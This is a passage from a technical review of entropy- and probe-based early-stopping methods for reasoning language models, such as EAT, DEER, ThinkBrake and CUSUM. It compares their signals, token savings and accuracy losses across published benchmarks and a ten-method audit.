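H(A₁ … A_N) = H(A₁) + H(A₂ | A₁) + … + H(A_N | A₁ … A_N₋₁)

The first term, EAT, is the uncertainty about the first token. Each later term is the average uncertainty about the next token once the earlier ones are known. No term can be negative, so the total entropy is at least as large as EAT. If the model is nearly certain of the exact tokens of its whole answer, EAT must therefore be close to zero.

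Suppose a model working on the ages problem writes one digit per token and gives the answers 99 and 109 equal probability. The first digit is then "9" or "1" with equal probability, and it determines every later digit. EAT is therefore 0.69, which is also the entropy of the whole answer, so one measurement is enough here.

Now suppose that the model gives 109 and 119 equal probability. The first digit is certain to be "1", so EAT is zero. The total entropy is still 0.69, all of it from the second digit. The chain rule holds in both cases, but in this one EAT gives the software none of the information it needs.

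The method suits multiple-choice questions best, because the answer is one letter and the entropy of the first token can be the entropy of the whole answer. It suits long outputs least, because the first token may contribute a negligible share of the total entropy. Many programs, for example, begin with the same few tokens whatever they compute. *Conformal Thinking* used only mathematics and science questions, mainly because existing uncertainty signals cannot handle tasks with less structured output.

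The experiments suggest that EAT often tracks how much the model's final answers vary on contest and science questions. When Wang and colleagues sampled 128 answers after each paragraph, the number of distinct answers typically fell to one as Pass@1 and EAT levelled off. On MATH-500 questions that the model seldom got right, the number of distinct answers and EAT both stayed high and fluctuated.

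### What the decomposition leaves unexplained

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of the link between EAT and accuracy. The chain rule gives only a lower bound, which falls short of justifying the stopping rule in three ways.

The bound does not explain why the first term should move with the others. EAT can be low however uncertain the model is about the rest of the answer, as when it is undecided between 109 and 119. The first term may move with the later ones because the opening of a reply depends on whether the model has a result to report. A model with a result might begin with a stock phrase, while one without might divide its probability between starting a summary, a guess or more working. EAT would then measure readiness to answer, which is only partly certainty about a particular answer, and the experiments do not separate the two.

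The entropy calculation does not include correctness, so entropy is the same whichever token is right. As with DEER's confidence, the link with Pass@1 is an empirical finding for particular models and benchmarks, and it fails on some questions, such as those where accuracy declines as the model keeps reasoning.

The bound also concerns the size of the entropy at one checkpoint, while the rule depends on how the entropy changes over several. The first term can stay constant while the sum changes. In the ages problem, the trial answer went from 112 to 119 to 109 between 256 and 512 tokens. If the model had been certain of each answer, the entropy of the first digit would have been zero every time, and the rule could have stopped the trace at 112. Stopping is safe only if the answer stays the same, and EAT can only suggest that it has.

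### What can follow the forced token

All of this assumes that the token after the forced end-of-thinking token begins an answer. QwQ-32B's habit of writing the end-of-thinking token more than once already cast doubt on that, and Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, measured the problem in four open models. They stopped traces with DEER and with DynaSoR, a method that probes at fixed intervals and exits when the trial answers agree. Then they counted how often the model later wrote a second end-of-thinking token. The table gives the average over five mathematics and science benchmarks:

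| Model | After DEER | After DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The text before the second token looked like more reasoning. It contained "Wait", which hardly ever appeared after the second token, and it was longer when the exit had cut more of the original trace. On MATH-500, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model never produced a second token after a trace that ended naturally. After a forced exit, the rate was low when less than a fifth of the trace had been removed and rose to about 40% when more than nine tenths had been. Koh and colleagues then increased the weight that the model gives to the inserted token while computing its reply. Second tokens became rarer, which supports their view that the first one had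 not fully taken effect. The two 14-billion-parameter models differ so much that training must matter as well as size.

Koh and colleagues did not test EAT, but their result affects what it can measure. In a model that tends to carry on reasoning, the distribution after the forced token includes tokens that resume the reasoning as well as tokens that start an answer. If the probability is split between the two, EAT is high, which is useful because the reasoning is probably unfinished. If the model is nearly certain to resume, EAT is low. A probability of 0.97 on a word that continues the reasoning gives about the same entropy as 0.97 on the first digit of the answer, so a rule that uses only the entropy cannot distinguish them.

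### The "Final answer:" prefix

One remedy is to add text after the end-of-thinking token. Wang and colleagues compared entropy measured directly after the token with entropy measured after appending "The final answer:". With this prefix, the entropy is measured near the start of the answer instead of at the opening of the reply.

They computed both versions with several models on the same traces. For two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, EAT followed Pass@1 only when the software added the prefix. For two models from later that year, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, EAT was already informative without it. Resumed reasoning can't be the only reason the older models need the prefix, since the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never wrote a second end-of-thinking token in the tests by Koh and colleagues. Another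 reason may be that its replies open with phrases that depend little on the state of the solution.

The prefix also helped the newer models slightly, so Wang and colleagues included it for all models in their main experiments. It adds very little computation, because the model processes the added words in a single pass instead of generating them. The prefix brings EAT closer to DEER, whose probe also begins with a prompt for the final answer. But EAT uses only the first position, and its prefix doesn't open a LaTeX box as DEER's prompt does, so the first token may still be a formatting choice.

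### The averaging window and the spacing of readings

To choose α, Wang and colleagues replayed stored MATH-500 traces from three reasoning models with α at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. For each value they swept the threshold δ, plotted accuracy against tokens used, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means more correct answers for the same number of tokens. Values around 0.1 to 0.2 worked well for most configurations, and results remained good at 0.4. With or without the prefix, EAT outperformed a fixed budget over a broad range of α values. The experiment used one trace per question, so it gives little information about how much the best α would vary between repeated runs.

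When α was 0.01, the software stopped traces too late. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the long window, about 100 paragraphs, which blurs recent changes. The uncorrected mean probably adds to the delay. By the formula for a constant reading, an entropy of 0.40 takes 22 paragraphs to meet a threshold of 0.001 when α is 0.2, and about 500 when α is 0.01. Few traces are that long. A looser threshold would shorten the wait, but it would also stop more traces that are still changing.

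EAT does not require paragraph breaks. Wang and colleagues computed it at these breaks because they had Pass@1 values at the same points and could compare the two directly. Some models may write a whole trace without a break, so the team also computed EAT every 50, 100 and 200 tokens on a few MATH-500 questions. The curves kept their shape, still followed Pass@1, and became smoother as the interval grew. The team could not measure the accuracy of stopping at these new points because it had no Pass@1 values there.

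Changing the interval also changes the rule. The window is measured in readings, so at α = 0.2 five readings cover about 250 tokens at the shortest interval and 1,000 at the longest. Smoother curves also have lower variance, so they fall below the same δ sooner. An operator who changes the spacing would therefore have to retune α and δ.

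## Can uncertainty be read from the ongoing trace without a probe?

EAT adds a token to the trace and DEER adds a whole trial answer. A signal taken from the next-token distributions that the model already computes as it writes would need no probe. But those distributions show how the reasoning is likely to continue, which may reveal little about the answer the model would give if it stopped.

### Entropy at a paragraph break

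The simplest signal of this kind is the entropy of the next token after each paragraph break, which is EAT without the end-of-thinking token. It takes as much computation as EAT, but Wang and colleagues found no clear relation between it and Pass@1. They suspect it reflects the stage of the reasoning, such as whether the model is in the middle of a step or about to start a new round of revision.

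A model that is certain the answer to the ages problem is 109 may still open its next paragraph with "So", "Wait" or "Let", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which gives a next-token entropy of 1.09 nats. Halfway through a long multiplication, the next line may be almost fixed, so the entropy is close to zero although the model has no answer yet.

The evidence comes from a handful of plotted questions, and Wang and colleagues did not build a stopping rule on this signal. This evidence counts against using raw entropy at a single position, but other uses of the same distributions may work better.

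### Comparing stopping with continuing

Entropy is the same whether "Wait" shares the probability equally with "So" or with the end-of-thinking token, but only in the second case is the model close to stopping. Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, base their rule on that difference. At the end of each sentence, the software forces the exit if

log [ p(y\*) / p(e) ] ≤ τ

where e is the end-of-thinking token and y\* is the most probable of all the other tokens. The default threshold τ is 0.1. Since exp(0.1) is about 1.105, the end-of-thinking token needs at least 90% of the probability of its strongest rival. With "Wait" at 0.50 and the end-of-thinking token at 0.46, the gap is 0.083 and the trace stops. With the end-of-thinking token at 0.40, the gap is 0.22 and the model continues.

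In one ThinkBrake example, the model has to count the values that adding brackets to 2·3·4·5+1 can produce. It finds all four (144, 126, 122 and 121), then writes "Wait", starts counting bracket arrangements instead of values, and answers 14. With ThinkBrake, it stops after finding the four values and answers correctly.

Song and colleagues defend the comparison with a single rival token by considering three states the model can be in:

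- The end-of-thinking token is already the most probable token. The model stops anyway, so the rule changes nothing.
- Entropy is high, with the probability spread over many tokens. The model is uncertain and should rarely be stopped. The top rival has more probability than any other, so comparing against it sets the strictest test.
- Entropy is low, with one or a few tokens holding nearly all the probability. If the end-of-thinking token comes close to the top rival here, its own probability must be large, so stopping is a likely continuation.

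The argument for the first state holds only if the software always picks the most probable token. In the experiments it sampled, so an end-of-thinking token with a probability of 0.5 would have been passed over half the time, whereas ThinkBrake makes the exit certain. The argument for high entropy is also incomplete, because a ratio ignores the absolute probabilities. If the top rival has 0.050 and the end-of-thinking token 0.046, the rule stops a model that had less than a 5% chance of stopping by itself at that step. Such stops are rare because the end-of-thinking token seldom comes this close to the top token when many tokens compete.

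A variant that uses the difference p(y\*) − p(e) lacks this protection. When the probability is spread so thinly that even the top rival falls below the limit, the variant stops the trace no matter how improbable the end-of-thinking token is. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the end-of-thinking token was not among the 20 most probable tokens at a third of this variant's exits. On the AIME problems, the variant got 30–35% right, the logarithmic rule 62–67%, and full reasoning 76–77%.

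The median entropy at ThinkBrake's exits on mathematics was only 0.018. A near-tie between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.69, so at an exit with an entropy of 0.018, the end-of-thinking token must have had a probability above 99%. The model was therefore about to stop by itself at at least half of these exits, and the savings must come from the others.

The rule can also be written as a change to the logits. The log of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits divided by the sampling temperature T, which controls how random the choice of token is. ThinkBrake therefore stops exactly where adding τT to the logit of the end-of-thinking token would make it the top choice. At a temperature of 0.6, this bonus is 0.06. Song and colleagues show that the bonus solves an optimisation problem in which ending the trace is rewarded and any departure from the model's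 original distribution is penalised. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, had also raised the logit of the end-of-thinking token, by an adaptive amount intended to end the trace early only when the model is confident.

ThinkBrake thus depends on how the model has learned to stop, which differs between models. Song and colleagues chose the threshold τ on a small set of mathematics problems. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the error rate was lowest at 0.1 and stayed close to that minimum up to 1.0. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning they chose 2.5, which lets the software stop the trace when the end-of-thinking token is twelve times less probable than the most probable token. If training has taught a model to keep checking, the end-of-thinking token may stay improbable long after the answer has stopped changing.

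### Averaging over many tokens

Entropy at a single position is noisy, so other methods combine values from many positions. *ThinkRouter* (2026) uses a rule called Cold Stop, from an earlier method, Soft Thinking. The software computes the entropy of every next-token distribution and counts consecutive values below a threshold. Any higher value resets the count, and when the count reaches a set length, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token. Such a rule can stop the reasoning too early, because a model also writes long runs of predictable tokens when it copies out a formula or restates the question.

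*Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) averages token entropy over everything the model writes in a round. For each token, the software rescales the 20 highest probabilities to add up to one and computes their entropy in bits. The model may reason for up to four rounds of 8,192 tokens each. If the mean entropy after the first round is at or below a threshold, the software returns that round's answer. Otherwise, the model continues.

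This decision is coarser than those DEER and EAT make. For example, the rule could not shorten Qwen3-32B's average arithmetic trace, because its 932 tokens fit within the first round.

To set the threshold, the operator runs the model on sample questions with known answers and groups the entropies by whether the answer was right. Sharma and Chopra propose four formulas for the threshold. In the table, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy, for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Cohen's d is the gap between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The last column applies each formula to their figures for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME 2024, where the entropy was 0.244 ± 0.094 for correct answers and 0.447 ± 0.114 for wrong ones (d = 1.95).

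| Threshold | Formula | Sample questions needed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy mean | μ_c | 5–10 | 0.244 |
| Information-theoretic | μ_c + σ_c ln(1 + d) | 15–20 | 0.346 |
| Bayesian | where normal curves fitted to the two groups cross | 25 or more | 0.346 |
| Scale-invariant | μ_c + [√d / (1 + √d)] (μ_w − μ_c)(1 − σ_c/μ_c) | 25 or more | 0.317 |

Their main results use the entropy mean. It is the strictest of the four because roughly half of the correct answers have entropy above the average for correct answers, and so get more reasoning.

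Fewer wrong answers pass when the entropies of right and wrong answers are further apart. If the entropies are normally distributed, about 4% of the wrong answers fall below the mean threshold on AIME 2024, compared with about 24% on GPQA Diamond, where the same model's entropies for right and wrong answers overlap much more (d = 0.72). Sharma and Chopra report that 92% of the GPQA questions below the threshold were answered correctly, but they scored the answer after all four rounds, so the figure may overstate the accuracy of the answers the rule would return. They also found no threshold that works for every model and benchmark.

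Mean entropy did not reliably separate correct from wrong answers in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model trained to follow instructions but not given the reinforcement learning used for reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, it was 0.242 for correct answers and 0.255 for wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The effect size was 0.19, compared with 0.66 to 1.95 for the other three models across the benchmarks. Sharma and Chopra conclude that the link between entropy and correctness emerges from advanced training after pre-training.

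One model on one benchmark is weak evidence for that conclusion. The signal on GPQA Diamond was also fairly weak in the other models, with effect sizes between 0.72 and 0.82, and the benchmark's 198 questions are too few to rule out a small effect in Llama. The comparison also doesn't divide the models cleanly, because the Qwen3 model, which had the largest effect size, is itself instruction-tuned. Still, the result shows that an operator should check a model on labelled questions before relying on its average entropy.

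### Two phases and the CUSUM test

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) follows uncertainty through whole traces, but its method needs a probe, and a longer one than EAT's. According to the paper's conference slides, the software interrupts the model every 128 tokens with a prompt for an answer, and the model writes a trial answer. The method averages the entropy over the tokens of that answer, not over the reasoning tokens. The definition requires only a prompt that draws out an answer, and that prompt can include a forced end-of-thinking token.

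On 100 problems in mathematics, science, coding and logic, reasoning traces went from an uncertain phase with high entropy to a confident phase with low entropy. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trial answers were less than 20% accurate in the first phase and more than 60% accurate in the second. Across three models, the switch came 30–34% of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52–56% on hard ones. Traces that switched later were less often correct.

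The averaged curve in Xu and colleagues' paper is weak evidence for their claim that the change is abrupt. They lined up the traces at the point where each one's entropy fell most sharply, which produces a steep drop in the average even if the individual traces are merely noisy. They also found that in 63% of a distilled 7-billion-parameter model's traces on AIME 2025, the evidence pointed back to the uncertain phase at least once after first pointing to the confident one. Another 36% made a clean transition, and 1% never became confident. The criterion is strict, since one contrary reading among dozens counts as going back, but the result shows why a stopping rule should not rely on a single low entropy value.

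To detect the change, they use CUSUM (cumulative sum), a test that E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the operator collects entropy readings from 100 traces and builds two histograms: f₀ for the uncertain phase and f₁ for the confident phase.
2. While the model reasons, the software takes a reading Hᵢ every 128 tokens.
3. It computes Zᵢ = log [f₁(Hᵢ) / f₀(Hᵢ)], which is positive if the reading is more typical of the confident phase and negative if it is more typical of the uncertain one.
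4. It updates a running sum, Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ), which starts at zero.
5. If Sᵢ reaches a threshold h, the software ends the trace.

Suppose that a low reading is four times as common in the confident phase as in the uncertain one, and a high reading four times less common. Each low reading then adds ln 4, or 1.39, and each high one subtracts 1.39. With h at 5:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
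|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | high | low | high | low | low | low | low |
| Z | −1.39 | 1.39 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| S | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 4.16 | 5.55 |

A rule that stopped at the first low reading would end the trace at reading 2. CUSUM ends it at reading 7, because the next high reading cancels the earlier evidence. Since the sum never falls below zero, a long uncertain phase does not delay the exit once the model becomes confident. On the traces that went back and forth, DEER lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, while CUSUM lost 1.5.

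If no change ever occurs, the test guarantees an average wait of at least exp(h) readings before a false alarm, where h is the threshold. A threshold of 6.9 would give an average of at least about 1,000 readings, or 128,000 tokens, far longer than most traces. Xu and colleagues tuned their thresholds on 100 problems and chose much higher values of 35, 65 and 125 for the three models. The guarantee assumes independent readings from two fixed distributions, but successive readings from one trace share most of their text. Xu and colleagues cite results showing that the test still detects a change in dependent data, but these results do not preserve the exact bound.

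The paper describes the high thresholds as a safety margin, because answers keep improving for about 20 readings after the change, but the margin is much wider than 20 readings. In the confident phase, the evidence grows by 0.87 to 1.31 per reading on average, so the sum needs roughly 40 to 95 readings, or 5,000 to 12,000 tokens, to reach the threshold h. Qwen3-4B-Thinking has the highest threshold, 125, and wrote 9,442 tokens on average for a GPQA Diamond question. A trace of that length would usually end by itself before the sum reached 125, even if the model had been confident from the start.

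### Do these results conflict?

The two-phase finding agrees with the behaviour of EAT. Both rely on prompting the model to answer, and neither is evidence about the entropy after a line break, which measures uncertainty about the next line of reasoning.

Sharma and Chopra's results come from ordinary tokens, but they compare traces from different questions. If a model's entropy is 0.2 throughout an easy problem and 0.5 throughout a hard one, the average shows which answer is more likely to be right. It doesn't show when either trace could have stopped, which is what Wang and colleagues tested.

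*ERR+* (2026) comes closer to a real disagreement. It tracks the running mean of token entropy in several reasoning models' traces on mathematics problems. In traces that led to a correct answer, the mean fell clearly after an exploratory start, while in an example that led to a wrong answer it stayed high. When traces were pooled over a whole dataset, the mean again fell more sharply in the correct ones. Token entropy within a trace can therefore indicate progress, at least after smoothing.

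A running mean is slow to reflect changes in entropy, however. If the entropy drops from 0.6 to 0.2 after 2,000 tokens, the mean is still 0.4 at 4,000. *ERR+* uses the pattern to design a reward for training, where this delay matters less than in a stopping rule. Wang and colleagues compared EAT only with the unsmoothed entropy at paragraph breaks, so their result doesn't show whether a shorter moving average over the reasoning tokens could do as well as the forced end-of-thinking token.

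## How much computation is saved, and how much accuracy is lost?

Published savings for these methods range from 11% to 80%, usually with little or no reported loss of accuracy. Nearly all of these figures come from the methods' own designers. When Nguyen and colleagues tested ten methods on the same traces, most lost accuracy, and some lost a great deal.

### The developers' own figures

The table lists what each group reports for its own method. "Points" are percentage points of accuracy.

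| Method | Models | Benchmarks | Compared with | Computation saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEER, first version | four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond | full trace | 31–43% | up 1.7–5.7 points |
| DEER, conference version | 11 models | 10, including GSM8K and LiveCodeBench | full trace | 19.1–80.1% | up 0.3–5.0 points |
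| EAT | three open models | MATH-500, AIME 2025 | fixed budget | 12–22% | equal |
| CoDE-Stop | Qwen3-4B and 14B, two models with 8 billion parameters | AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond | full trace | 25–50% | down 1.5–5.2 points |
| Mean token entropy | gpt-oss-20b and 120b, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 | AIME 2024 and 2025, GPQA Diamond | four rounds of up to 8,192 tokens | 25–50% | equal |
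| CUSUM | three open models | reasoning benchmarks | full trace | 11.1% | 63.06%, which is 3.28 points above DEER |

Yang and colleagues measured the length of DEER's output in words, not tokens. Hosseini and colleagues calculated the 25–50% savings for CoDE-Stop from reasoning tokens alone. They also averaged the percentages from four benchmarks, so short arithmetic traces count as much as contest-problem traces seven times as long. By their count of total tokens per question, which includes the probes, CoDE-Stop saved 19–43%.

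The savings that Sharma and Chopra report for mean token entropy are probably shares of questions, not of tokens. Each AIME set has 30 questions, and every AIME saving in their summary is a whole number of thirtieths: 36.7% is 11/30, 40% is 12/30 and 43.3% is 13/30. Counting the questions that stopped after the first round would give such figures. But those questions still use tokens in the first round, so with four equally long rounds, stopping 40% of the questions would save only 30% of the tokens. Sharma and Chopra also report two different savings for the same threshold formula, model and benchmark, 43.3% in one table and 24% in another. Accuracy may be unchanged because they scored the questions below the threshold, which would have stopped early, by their answers after all four rounds.

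### What the baseline does to the figure

Suppose a model's full traces average 10,000 tokens and give 90% accuracy, and cutting every trace at 5,000 tokens also gives 90%. An adaptive method that reaches 90% with 4,000 tokens saves 60% compared with the full trace but only 20% compared with the fixed budget. EAT's 12–22% saving may therefore be a better result than a much larger saving measured against the full trace.

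In Sharma and Chopra's data, a fixed budget works well on some benchmarks but not others. On AIME 2024, the Qwen3 model answered 70% of the questions correctly after one round and 73.3% after four, a difference of one question. Always stopping after the first round would have lost that one answer and saved about three quarters of the tokens, again assuming rounds of equal length. On GPQA Diamond, the same policy would have lowered accuracy by almost 14 percentage points.

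Wang and colleagues compared EAT at 40 values of its threshold δ with 40 fixed budgets of 250 to 10,000 tokens. They generated one long trace per question and simulated every stopping point on it. EAT reached the same average Pass@1 with fewer tokens. The saving was smaller for a distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model than for a newer 8-billion-parameter model, because the newer model writes longer traces. The GPQA results cover only questions the model eventually solved, and on the full set EAT showed no gain. Wang and colleagues also claim no advantage on questions that require a software tool call, because the model usually found the right call with hardly any reasoning.

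Hosseini and colleagues compared several methods on one shared set of stored traces, so their results allow a fairer ranking. The table gives the total tokens saved compared with full reasoning, with probes included, and the change in accuracy, averaged over the four benchmark groups:

| Model | DEER | EAT | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25%, −1.0 points | 19%, −4.8 points | 29%, −1.5 points |
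| Qwen3-14B | 38%, −3.7 points | 16%, −4.8 points | 43%, −5.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 16%, −1.8 points | 9%, −3.5 points | 22%, −2.7 points |
| Nemotron 8B | 16%, −1.2 points | 5%, −2.7 points | 19%, −1.9 points |

DEER saved more computation than EAT and lost less accuracy with all four models. This is evidence against EAT, but it comes from a group that was presenting a rival method and chose the settings. They smoothed EAT over about ten readings, although Wang and colleagues recommend about five, and they included the GPQA questions that the models could not solve. The table reports each method at only one setting, so it doesn't show how EAT would have done at a stricter threshold.

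A lower token cap provides a simple baseline for these savings. Hosseini and colleagues repeated the experiment with the maximum length halved to 16,384 tokens. For full reasoning with Qwen3-4B, this reduced token use by 13% and accuracy by 1.6 points. Under the original cap, DEER and CoDE-Stop saved about twice as much and lost no more accuracy, so they clearly beat the lower cap with this model.

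### Where DEER's accuracy gains came from

DEER improved accuracy in tests by Yang and colleagues but reduced it in tests by Hosseini and colleagues, and the two groups treated unfinished traces differently. Yang and colleagues limited each output to 16,384 tokens and counted full traces that were unfinished at the limit as wrong, because they had produced no answer. In one of their examples, DEER exited with the correct answer after the first chunk, while full reasoning kept checking the answer until it ran out of tokens. Hosseini and colleagues forced an answer from every full trace that reached their limit of 32,768 tokens, which gives full reasoning some of the same benefit as an early exit. Part of DEER's reported gain therefore probably comes from forcing the model to answer, which a fixed token budget can also do.

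The average gains also depend on small benchmarks. The largest gain, 5.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, is an average over four benchmarks. The average gives the 40 problems of AMC 2023 (another American mathematics contest) the same weight as the 500 problems of MATH-500, and five more correct answers on AMC account for more than half of the gain. Over all 768 questions, DEER got 19 more right, a gain of 2.5 points. Yang and colleagues drew one answer per question, so a few of these differences could be due to chance.

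The gains didn't carry over to every model and task. With QwQ-32B, which doesn't reliably stop at an inserted end-of-thinking token, DEER shortened the output by 24% and made three more errors than full reasoning. The tests on programming tasks used a 14-billion-parameter model and a stricter threshold of 0.97. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, DEER shortened the output by 62.7% and raised accuracy by 4.3 points. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks call on many software libraries, it shortened the output by 67.1% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

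### The price of the probes

A method saves computation only if it cuts more tokens than its probes use. EAT's probe uses the least computation of the methods here, since each reading takes about as long as generating one token. On MATH-500, EAT needed fewer tokens than a fixed budget even when Wang and colleagues counted each reading as one extra token.

Wang and colleagues found that generating a complete answer took more than 50 times as long as an EAT reading, partly because the model often summarises its reasoning before stating the result. When they stopped traces by counting distinct sampled answers, the samples used far more tokens than stopping early saved.

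DEER's probe lies in between. To compare it with EAT, Wang and colleagues computed a confidence score from five tokens of a trial answer on MATH-500, using a model with 8 billion parameters. EAT matched or nearly matched its accuracy at every level of token use, with a fifth of the probing computation, and the confidence score was slightly noisier. The test compares the two signals rather than the complete methods. Both signals seem to have gone through the same moving-average rule, whereas DEER stops at a fixed confidence and probes only at transition words.

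That difference in checkpoints can reverse which method uses more tokens on probes. EAT probes at every paragraph, while Qwen3-4B writes "Wait" only about 14 times in an average AIME trace. With this model, Hosseini and colleagues measured 285 probe tokens per AIME question for DEER and 494 for EAT. Over all benchmarks, DEER's probes added about 2% to the reasoning tokens and EAT's about 3.5%, so both overheads are small next to the savings.

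For other methods, the probes used to decide when to stop cancel the savings. Think or Not, which generates several trial answers at each checkpoint to estimate their entropy, cut Qwen3-4B's reasoning from 8,344 tokens to 6,595. But the trial answers added about 5,000 tokens, making the total 40% higher than without early stopping. Accuracy was also almost nine points lower.

Token counts are only a rough guide to running time. Yang and colleagues timed plain DEER, without branch-parallel decoding, on MATH-500 and AMC 2023 and found that it took 43–47% less time than full reasoning. They ran it on a basic software library without the scheduling that commercial services use. In batched runs by Xiang and colleagues, DEER shortened the output but took longer.

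### Ten methods on the same traces

The audit by Nguyen and colleagues, from late 2026, is the broadest comparison so far, covering ten methods, five open models and eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks test mathematics, science and academic knowledge, one tests programming (LiveCodeBench), and two test factuality. The factuality benchmarks are TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up content.

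If each method generated its own trace, some would get lucky and others wouldn't. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this with a replay:

1. The model reasons about each question once, to the end or to a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the software stores the trace.
2. The software replays the stored trace. At each checkpoint, the model writes one probe, which all the methods share. Each method uses only as many of its tokens as its own design requires.
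3. When a method decides to stop, the software forces the exit at that point, and the model writes a full answer for that method. The other methods continue along the trace.
4. The software adds up all the tokens that the method would have used, including reasoning, probes and the final answer.

The replay gives the same decisions as a live run if the method doesn't alter the trace before it stops, which holds for DEER and EAT. Nguyen and colleagues ran the two smallest benchmarks three times and the others once.

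### TITE, a score for accuracy and cost together

A method can score well on accuracy by rarely stopping early, or on token use by stopping immediately, so Nguyen and colleagues combine the two in a score called Target-Integrated Token Efficiency (TITE). It measures how efficiently a method uses tokens to reach a series of accuracy targets, compared with the hindsight oracle, which picks the smallest successful budget for each question.

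The targets range from the accuracy the model has with no thinking up to the accuracy of the oracle. For each target, the software sorts the method's correct answers by cost and finds the cost at which enough of them have accumulated. The efficiency at that target is

e(q) = min(1, C_H(q) / C_m(q))

where q is the target's position in the range, C_H is the oracle's cost and C_m the method's. If the method never reaches the target, the efficiency is zero. TITE is the average over 1,000 evenly spaced targets.

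Take an invented set of ten questions. With no thinking, the model gets four right, and the oracle gets eight right. The 1,000 targets then fall into four equal groups, which require five, six, seven and eight correct answers:

| Correct answers required | Oracle's cost (tokens) | Method's cost (tokens) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 1,200 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 800 | 2,000 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 0.50 |
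| 8 | 3,000 | never reached | 0 |

The method's TITE is 0.35, the average of the last column. For example, when each one's correct answers are ranked from fewest tokens to most, the oracle's fifth used 600 tokens and the method's used 1,200.

TITE does not count the tokens a method uses on questions it gets wrong. The method in the example gets three questions wrong, and its score would be 0.35 whether it used 500 tokens or 30,000 on each of them. Since wrong traces tend to be the longest, TITE leaves out a large part of the computation, and a method like CoDE-Stop does not score higher for abandoning a hopeless trace.

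The top of the range is also higher than full reasoning can reach. With gpt-oss-20b on mathematics and science, a method that kept all of full reasoning's accuracy and used the same amount of computation as the oracle would score only about 0.86.

### Mathematics and science

These are the audit's results for gpt-oss-20b on its mathematics, science and academic benchmarks:

| Policy | Accuracy | TITE |
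|---|---|---|
| Hindsight oracle | 0.894 | – |
| Full reasoning | 0.824 | – |
| Statistical Early Exit | 0.824 | 0.191 |
| PUMA | 0.799 | 0.278 |
| DEER | 0.773 | 0.381 |
| EntroCut | 0.773 | 0.380 |
| CoDE-Stop | 0.601 | 0.254 |
| No thinking | 0.381 | – |

Statistical Early Exit, which tracks signs of uncertainty in the trace, kept all the accuracy because it saved very few tokens. DEER and EntroCut, which stops when the entropy in its probe is low, had the best TITE of the ten methods and lost about five points of accuracy. PUMA, which also checks whether new reasoning repeats earlier steps, lost half as much accuracy but saved less.

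DEER's accuracy covers about three quarters of the range between no thinking and the oracle. Its TITE of 0.381 implies an average efficiency of about a half on the targets it reached, so its correct answers took roughly twice as much computation as the oracle's.

A policy can also have a high TITE despite a large loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues built a combined policy in which several methods vote on when to stop. With Gemma 4 E4B, it had the highest TITE on mathematics and science, 0.406, but its accuracy was 0.458, compared with 0.604 for full reasoning. They also chose its voters and voting threshold by their TITE across the benchmarks, which favours it in the comparison.

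### Code and factual questions

DEER's loss of accuracy varied more between models than between subjects. The table gives its accuracy minus that of full reasoning, in points:

| Model | Mathematics and science | Code | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | −3.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −5.1 | +1.8 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −11.6 | −5.4 | −10.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −8.1 | −8.5 | −5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | −3.9 | −1.7 | +2.5 |

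On code, low efficiency was the larger problem. For four of the five models, no policy reached a TITE of 0.15. With gpt-oss-20b, DEER solved slightly more LiveCodeBench problems than full reasoning did, but its TITE was only 0.074. It covered about 60% of the accuracy range, so its efficiency on the targets it reached was about an eighth of the oracle's. These results are much weaker than the cuts of more than 60% that Yang and colleagues reported on HumanEval and BigCodeBench. The models differ, and LiveCodeBench consists of competitive-programming problems, which demand more reasoning than short exercises. The code results leave out methods that compare complete trial answers, because writing a whole program at each checkpoint would have taken too much computation.

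Reasoning adds little on the factuality benchmarks. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.524 with no thinking and 0.569 with full reasoning. DEER scored 0.465 and EntroCut 0.459, both lower than no thinking despite using more computation on thousands of probes and partial traces, and both had a TITE of zero. Even a method that matched full reasoning's score with only the oracle's computation would have had a TITE of about 0.28, because most of the range lies above what the model achieves with full reasoning. The low TITE scores in this category therefore reflect the benchmarks as well as the methods.

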